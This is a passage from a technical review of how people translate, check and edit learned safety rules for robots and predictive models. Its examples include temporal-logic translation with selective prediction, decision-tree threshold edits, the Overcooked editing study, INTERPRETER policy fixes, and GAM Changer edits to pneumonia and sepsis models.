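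A program that replaces each symbol with a fixed phrase avoids this risk because it does not infer what the author meant. The resulting text is clumsy, and participants in the 2023 capture-the-flag experiment judged such text no more accurately than they judged formulas.

### Withholding doubtful translations

A translator does less damage if it can decline to answer. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, add this option, known as selective prediction, to existing translators. Their system gives each formula a suspicion score based on two checks:

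- A language model translates the formula back into English, and another model compares the result with the original instruction.
- The translator repeats the task five times, and a program checks how many of the formulas are equivalent.

The system then uses examples with known answers to set a threshold, and withholds any formula whose score is above it. One instruction required that if one condition holds, a second must hold from 3 to 12 time units later. The translator attached the interval to the wrong operator. Applied to the alarm rule, its formula would require the robot to stand still during alarms between 3 and 12 seconds from now, but would not cover an alarm at 20 seconds. The formula was well formed and its English version read smoothly, but the system withheld it because its timing received a low mark in the comparison.

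Neither check is reliable alone. GPT-5.2 got 48% of its STL translations wrong, and even when its repeated answers agreed, 37.5% were wrong. With both checks combined, a wrong formula got a higher suspicion score than a correct one about 71% of the time. Some of the remaining errors come from the benchmark, which gives conflicting reference formulas for 114 instructions.

Wang and colleagues' system lets the user set a risk budget, for example 10%, and guarantees that on average no more than that share of all instructions lead to an accepted wrong formula. The error rate among accepted formulas can be higher. With a 10% budget, the system accepted 34.7% of the STL translations. At that rate, it would accept 347 formulas from 1,000 instructions, and up to 100 of those, or 29%, could be wrong. For LTL, where GPT-5.2 was wrong in 50% to 65% of cases, the system could not meet the 10% budget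 and withheld everything. A translator trained for a logic of spatial relations made fewer errors, and the system accepted 89% of its output.

The guarantee also assumes that new instructions resemble the ones used to set the threshold. When Wang and colleagues set the threshold on instructions of one level of complexity and tested it on another, the share of accepted errors rose to between 11% and 15%. Filtering out unusual instructions brought the share back under 10% in four of six cases.

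### Timelines

Engineers often draw timelines when they specify and check requirements. *What's in a Name?*, by Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, applies this idea to LTL with ltl2timeline, a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend that developers who aren't experts in logic compare this drawing with the language model's explanation of the formula, but they did not test whether this helps such developers find errors. A drawing could at least distinguish the two alarm rules that share an English sentence, because the version with "weak until" needs an extra line on which the reset never comes.

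## Experiments and cases in which people edited the rules

A reviewer who finds a fault in a learned rule still has to identify the clause responsible, change it without causing another fault, and check what else the change affected and whether the robot will behave differently.

The faulty clause in a specification can be hard to find even when the fault is obvious. Chechik and colleagues summarise a study by Alcino Cunha and others, who gave students several kinds of hint about mistakes in their formal specifications. Only hints that gave the exact location of the error improved the students' immediate performance. The usual hint is a counterexample, which shows that a specification is wrong but not which part to change.

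Whether an edit changes the robot's behaviour depends on how the robot uses the rule:

- If the rule is a tree that serves as the robot's policy, the edit takes effect at the next step.
- If a shield enforces the rule, the edit also takes effect at once. But the policy learned its job under the old rule, so it may keep proposing actions that the shield now blocks, and the robot may get stuck.
- If the rule only supplied a penalty during training, the robot behaves as before until somebody retrains it.
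- If engineers extracted the rule to describe a neural network, editing the description does nothing to the network.

### Moving the threshold at the top of a tree

Suppose a learner has produced this rule for the warehouse robot, which can now raise its load:

```
nearest person closer than 2 m?
├─ yes: speed above 0.5 m/s?
│       ├─ yes: forbidden
│       └─ no:  allowed
└─ no:  load raised?
        ├─ yes: speed above 0.3 m/s?
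        │       ├─ yes: forbidden
        │       └─ no:  allowed
        └─ no:  speed above 2 m/s?
                ├─ yes: forbidden
                └─ no:  allowed
```

The branch for a nearby person has no test for the load, perhaps because no recording showed a raised load that close to anyone. An engineer who wants robots to slow down earlier changes the 2 metres at the top to 4. Every state with a person between 2 and 4 metres away then moves from one branch to the other:

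| Load | Speed | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowered | up to 0.5 m/s | allowed | allowed |
| lowered | 0.5 to 2 m/s | allowed | forbidden |
| lowered | above 2 m/s | forbidden | forbidden |
| raised | up to 0.3 m/s | allowed | allowed |
| raised | 0.3 to 0.5 m/s | forbidden | allowed |
| raised | above 0.5 m/s | forbidden | forbidden |

Robots with a lowered load now slow down earlier, as the engineer wanted. But a robot with a raised load, the most dangerous kind, may now drive at 0.4 metres per second when somebody is 3 metres away, which the old rule forbade. The engineer could easily overlook this because the test that no longer applies is in a part of the tree that the edit did not change.

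A safer edit is to leave the tree unchanged and add the group "closer than 4 metres and faster than 0.5 metres per second" to the list of forbidden situations. The groups in that list are joined by "or", so adding one can only forbid more and deleting one can only forbid less. Changing a test near the top of a tree can forbid some situations that were allowed and allow others that were forbidden.

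Making a rule stricter can make it impossible for any robot to obey. If somebody adds "leave the aisle within 10 seconds of an alarm" to the rule against moving before a reset, a robot in the aisle must break one of the two clauses whenever the reset takes longer than 10 seconds. Each clause is sensible, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time will miss the conflict. A program can check for such conflicts before the edit reaches a robot.

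### Comparing the old rule with the new one

A solver can also find the unintended effects of an edit by searching once for a trace that only the old rule accepts and once for a trace that only the new rule accepts. Roy and Huang's method similarly searches for traces on which rival formulas disagree.

An example from Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, shows how this works. A radiation therapy machine has an X-ray mode, in which a metal spreader must weaken the beam before it reaches the patient. The original rule is

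G (X-ray mode → spreader in).

This turns out to be too strict, because the spreader may already be out before the machine has finished switching to another mode. That is harmless as long as the beam is off, so the revised rule is

G ((X-ray mode ∧ beam on) → spreader in).

The search for traces that only the old rule accepts finds nothing, so the edit forbids nothing new. The search for traces that only the new rule accepts finds a one-step trace in which the machine is in X-ray mode with the spreader out and the beam off.

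Printing every difference would be useless because there are too many. Three predicates give eight possible states at each step, of which the old rule permits six and the new one seven. The rules therefore disagree on 7¹⁰ − 6¹⁰ traces of ten steps, or about 222 million. All of them contain the state in the one-step trace, so a good tool would show that trace first and then search for a disagreement without that state. Here there is none, so the engineer only has to decide whether it is acceptable for the spreader to be out in X-ray mode while the beam is off.

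After an edit that forbids something new, someone also has to verify the machine again. If the edit only loosens a rule, earlier proofs still hold, because any machine that satisfies the stricter rule also satisfies the looser one.

Showing such differences while a person edits is still a research idea. At the seminar that Chechik and colleagues describe, Allison Sullivan discussed applying "live programming" to specifications. In live programming, the code editor runs a program while someone is still writing it. She said the equivalent for a specification is to show why two formulas differ.

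### Editing a partner in a cooking game

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct experiment on editing. Fifty people played a version of the video game Overcooked with a computer-controlled partner. The two players had 200 time steps to collect ingredients, cook soups and deliver them, and they shared the score.

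There were two tasks. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the players, so they have to pass items across it. In Optional Collaboration, they can work alone or together, but a soup with mixed ingredients earns 50 points and a soup with one ingredient earns 30.

In four of the five conditions, the partner followed a decision tree. The tree could test 13 true-or-false features, such as what each player was holding, and its leaves gave probabilities for actions such as fetching an onion. Paleja and colleagues trained trees with 256 leaves by reinforcement learning, then removed the branches that no state could reach. The resulting trees had two leaves for Forced Coordination and three for Optional Collaboration. In the fifth condition, the partner was a neural network trained with a wide range of simulated partners.

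| Condition | Partner | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | tree | the participant edited the tree |
| Automatic revision | tree | a program retrained the tree for five minutes and showed the result |
| Viewing | unchanging tree | the participant looked at the tree |
| Hidden tree | unchanging tree | the participant saw a pause screen |
| Network | unchanging network | the participant saw a pause screen |

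Each condition had ten participants, who played four rounds of each task and tried to get their best score in the last one. Those in the editing condition could add or remove tests and change the features, actions and probabilities. They had unlimited time, but the tree could have at most 16 leaves.

In Optional Collaboration, people who edited the tree scored significantly higher than people who only viewed it. Both the editing group and the automatic revision group improved significantly over the four rounds. In Forced Coordination, editing had no significant advantage over viewing, and no group improved significantly.

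People who could see the tree but not change it did not do measurably better than people whose partner followed the same tree without showing it to them. But the study had only ten people per group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. At that size, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

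The network was generally the better partner. It beat all four tree conditions in Forced Coordination and every tree condition except editing in Optional Collaboration, where its lead over the editing group was not significant. The network already had much of this advantage with the simulated partners from training, averaging 403 points in Forced Coordination and 295 in Optional Collaboration, against 315 and 171 for the trees. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of readability. Still, several people in the editing group outscored everyone in the network group in the later rounds of Forced Coordination.

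None of the groups scored close to a simple hand-written program. In Optional Collaboration, two scripted players who shared ingredients scored 408 points, while two who worked separately scored 306.

Participants disagreed about how usable the editing tool was. Their usability scores averaged 58, with a standard deviation of 28. Some scores were above 75, which Paleja and colleagues count as good, and others were below 35, which they count as poor. In Optional Collaboration, participants who were familiar with decision trees improved more than the others.

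Edits to the small starting trees were imprecise because each leaf covered so many situations. Thirteen true-or-false features have 8,192 combinations, and a tree with two leaves divides them in half. Changing the action at one leaf therefore changes the partner's behaviour for 4,096 combinations, although many of them never occur in the game. In a full tree with 16 leaves, one leaf covers 512. A program could compare the old and new trees on all 8,192 combinations almost instantly, but participants had to look at the new tree and play another round to see the effect of their edits. Paleja and colleagues suggest adding verification or a simulation before the next round.

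The experiment measured team scores, not safety. In Forced Coordination, the editing group's scores dropped after the first round before rising again. A bad edit in the game loses the team a few soups, and the player notices within minutes, whereas an edit that removes protection against a rare hazard might have no visible effect for years. The participants were university students aged 18 to 32, mostly in engineering, not engineers who maintain such systems professionally.

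### Edits by the people who built the system

In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues edited their own policies. Their system, INTERPRETER, distils a neural network into a decision tree and prints the tree as a short Python program. Each test in the tree uses either one measurement or the difference between two, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's.

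With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games. In tests on simulated robots, they matched the networks on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but could not control Walker2d or Hopper, which have to balance on legs. Tasks of that kind may have no policy short enough for a person to edit.

They made changes to three of the Atari programs:

- *Seaquest.* The game's manual tells the player to rescue divers with a submarine, but the reward comes mainly from shooting enemies, so the agent seldom took divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues put one line at the start of a 32-node program, which sends the submarine up if a diver's recorded position is above zero. The share of games in which the agent rescued at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.
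- *Pong.* One of the program's six tests used the opponent's height instead of the ball's. The two heights are 99.9% correlated in normal play, so the mistake does no harm until the opponent behaves differently. In a variant where the opponent stands still after hitting the ball, many policies do badly. Replacing the opponent's height with the ball's prevented this and left performance in the normal game unchanged.
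- *Tennis.* No single program matched the network. Kohler and colleagues distilled two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, and wrote a short program that switches between them. The combination beat single programs with 32 and 64 nodes.

The Pong edit required no retraining, whereas an earlier fix for the same fault involved training a new network with the opponent hidden from its input. Someone reading the rules can find this kind of fault, which ordinary testing misses.

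The Seaquest edit is short, but it needs careful checking because the new line comes first. Whenever its condition is true, it overrides all the learned behavior, including avoiding enemies. The rescue rate measures only the intended improvement, so an engineer would also want to know how often the submarine now hits something on its way up.

In all three cases, the editors had built the system, and earlier research had already described the faults in Seaquest and Pong. Nineteen machine learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's Pong policy as easier to interpret and trust than policies from three other systems, but Kohler and colleagues do not report asking them to edit it. The examples show that experts can fix a known fault by editing a line or two. Whether other people would find the fault and fix it correctly remains untested.

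An expert's rule for fertilising maize applied 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser about 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. INTERPRETER's program reproduced the expert's actions exactly in simulation, but its tests use quantities such as the nitrogen level minus the number of days since sowing. A farmer who wanted to move the first dose to day 42 would find no line that tests the number of days alone. A program that copies a rule exactly can still be hard to edit because its thresholds differ from the expert's.

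### Correcting a medical model

Doctors have worked on edits to models that may affect patients. These models predict risks from hospital records and do not learn constraints from demonstrations, yet they raise the same problem of how to correct a pattern that is true in the data but dangerous in use.

The best-known case began in the mid-1990s, when researchers were building models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One system learned readable rules, including one that said a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers showed this rule to doctors at the next project meeting, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that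 hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Sending these patients home because the model rated them low-risk would have deprived them of that care.

Neural networks were the most accurate models, and the researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from them. They still rejected the networks because they could not tell which similar patterns the networks had learned. They used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could change.

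Caruana and colleagues later applied a more accurate kind of readable model to the same patients. A *generalised additive model* adds up one curve for each measurement:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k).

The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of death, and β₀ is a fixed baseline. Each curve can be plotted, and the model may also include terms for pairs of measurements. Suppose the model predicts log-odds of −2.2 for a patient with asthma, a risk of about 10%, and the asthma term contributes −0.3 to the log-odds. Removing the term raises the log-odds to −1.9, a risk of about 13%. Changing it to +0.3 instead raises them to −1.6, a risk of about 17%.

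This structure limits the side effects of an edit. Changing the asthma term alters the log-odds of every patient with asthma by the same amount, whatever their age or temperature, and does not move anyone to a different branch. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not bias the predictions overall.

But other terms can contain the same pattern. In the new model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. If only the asthma term were removed, the model would still underestimate the risk for some patients with lung disease. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could be worse, because related measurements might then absorb its effect.

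Tests on held-out patients cannot identify the right correction. Those patients received the same intensive care as the patients in the training data, so the faulty model predicts their deaths well and the corrected one may score lower. In a lecture, Caruana (2022) pointed out that the unedited model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Similarly, if the people demonstrating a task to a robot shared a bad habit, correcting it in the learned rule will make the rule fit the demonstrations less well.

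### Tools for careful editing

Removing a term from a model used to require writing code. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, which lets people edit the curves of an additive model on a screen. A user can select part of a curve and flatten it, replace it with a straight line, or make it rise steadily while changing it as little as possible.

After each edit, the tool recalculates the model's accuracy for all the sample patients and for those the edit affects. It also lists characteristics that are unusually common among the affected patients. Users can undo any edit, attach a reason to it and return to earlier versions, and they must confirm all edits before saving the model.

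A physician on the team used it to edit a model, based on 26,564 patients, that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. The model's risk curve had a peak at a temperature of 96°F, which has no physiological explanation, and a dip between 103 and 104°F, which might have reflected delays in treatment. The physician smoothed out both. The model also gave children with extremely low blood pressure a lower risk than children with moderately low blood pressure. Many of the extreme readings were probably measurement errors, but the physician raised the risk for them anyway, preferring a false alarm to a missed case. A large hospital planned to adapt the edited model for its own use.

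A machine learning researcher edited the pneumonia model after discussing the changes with a physician. The researcher removed the effect of asthma, which Wang and colleagues describe as a step in the right direction because asthma may actually raise the risk. The researcher also corrected a drop in predicted risk after age 100, which could have led a hospital to deny care to its oldest patients.

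The age edit shows why overall accuracy is a poor check. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 sample patients and caused the model to misclassify two more of them. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, but accuracy among the affected patients fell by about 7 percentage points. The tool also showed that these patients were disproportionately women. An engineer who edits a safety rule needs the same breakdown, because the edit may affect only a tiny share of all recorded driving.

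### Disagreement among professional editors

Wang and colleagues also had seven data scientists who used additive models at work try the tool. All seven gave it the highest score for enjoyment, though they had volunteered through the website of a software library for such models. Several already edited models in other ways. Two worked under rules that require lenders to explain their decisions to loan applicants, so they had to remove patterns that made no sense as explanations. One said the log of edits would help in writing documentation for auditors.

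The data scientists did not agree on what to change. In a model of loan repayment, people with almost no debt had a lower predicted chance of repaying than people with slightly more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one to make the trend consistent and the other to avoid penalizing people for having no debt. A third was uncomfortable with the change and wanted to consult finance experts, and a fourth kept the pattern.

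One participant worried that the tool makes editing too easy: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards cannot prevent harmful edits and call for guidelines. Their study measured what professionals do but not how well they do it, because it had no correct answer to compare the edits with.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how well professional engineers edit safety rules learned from demonstrations. The practitioners who rated AutoSpec's rules for software agents suggested edits, but nobody tested those edits, and Symplex has had no trial with users. Two 2025 studies in the report by Chechik and colleagues cover related skills. In an experiment on how software engineers understand logic, Ilia Shevrin and Shahar Maoz tested 181 participants on formulas without temporal operators. Formulas with fewer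 negations and operators were easier to understand. Shevrin and Maoz then wrote a program that rewrites formulas in a more readable form, and a second experiment with 57 people provided strong evidence that it helps. Such a program could make a rule more readable after each edit, though the rewritten rule may be harder to match with the previous version.

Ma'ayan, Maoz and Ringert compared two ways of developing temporal specifications from which a program builds a controller. Dividing the specification into modules made faults quicker to find and led to fewer specifications that no controller could satisfy. Building the specification up in small steps felt more natural and made it easier to check along the way. Both findings suggest keeping edits small and local, but the participants wrote their own specifications, whereas someone editing a learned rule has to understand a formula that no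 person designed.

### Letting a program make the edit

An engineer can describe the correction with examples and let a program work out the new formula, instead of changing the formula by hand. Ordinary LTL learning is unsuitable for this because it starts from scratch and may return a formula that fits the examples but is quite unlike the old one.

Zhang and colleagues let the user set strict conditions on the formula, for example that it must begin with "always" or must mention a particular predicate. The user can also state preferences, such as using certain predicates as often as possible. The program passes both to a solver, which satisfies every condition and as many of the preferences as it can, in order of priority.

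They use the method to repair a specification for a robot arm. The old formula is F green ∧ G ¬red, which means that the arm must reach the green region and never enter the red one. The designer now also wants it to visit the blue region, and labels new recordings according to whether it did. The repair then works as follows:

1. Write the old formula as a tree of operators. It has five links, such as the one from "eventually" to "green".
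2. Require the new formula to accept every good recording and reject every bad one.
3. Among the formulas that do so, keep as many of the five links as possible.
4. Among those that remain, choose the smallest.

The result is F green ∧ G ¬red ∧ F blue, which keeps all five links and adds three, without anyone having to decide where to put the new clause.

The solver minimises changes to the formula's text, not to the behaviour it permits. A small change can therefore have a large effect, as with the patrol robot whose formula had "not" and "always" in the wrong order. The engineer should compare the old and new formulas by searching for traces that satisfy only one of them.

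Limiting how a rule can be edited can rule out some unexpected effects in advance. For the radiation machine, Zhang and colleagues allowed the program only to add conditions to the "if" part of the rule and alternatives to the "then" part. Edits of this form cannot forbid anything the old rule allowed. The traces labelled as unsafe stop the program from relaxing the rule too far, but only for the kinds of unsafe behaviour they cover.

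The method repaired all 20 robot-arm specifications in a test, taking 37 seconds on average. Neider and Gavran's earlier program, set to list formulas until it reached an acceptable one, solved only one within the three-minute limit. On 78 problems that involved relaxing a rule, the new method solved 53 and the older program solved 30. The robot-arm formulas had only three predicates. The labels contained no mistakes, because a program had generated the recordings from the correct formula and altered versions of it.

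Zhang and colleagues intend the method mainly for experts and tool builders. Users have to write their conditions in first-order logic, and requesting a formula of the form "whenever this happens, that eventually follows" takes four lines. No user study has tested whether engineers state these conditions correctly. A simpler option is *sketching*, which Daniel Neider presented at the seminar on specifications. The engineer writes the parts of the formula they are sure of, leaves gaps elsewhere, and supplies examples that a program uses to fill the gaps. To correct the alarm rule, an engineer could write G (alarm → ?), which keeps the trigger, so the program has to learn only what the robot must do after an alarm.
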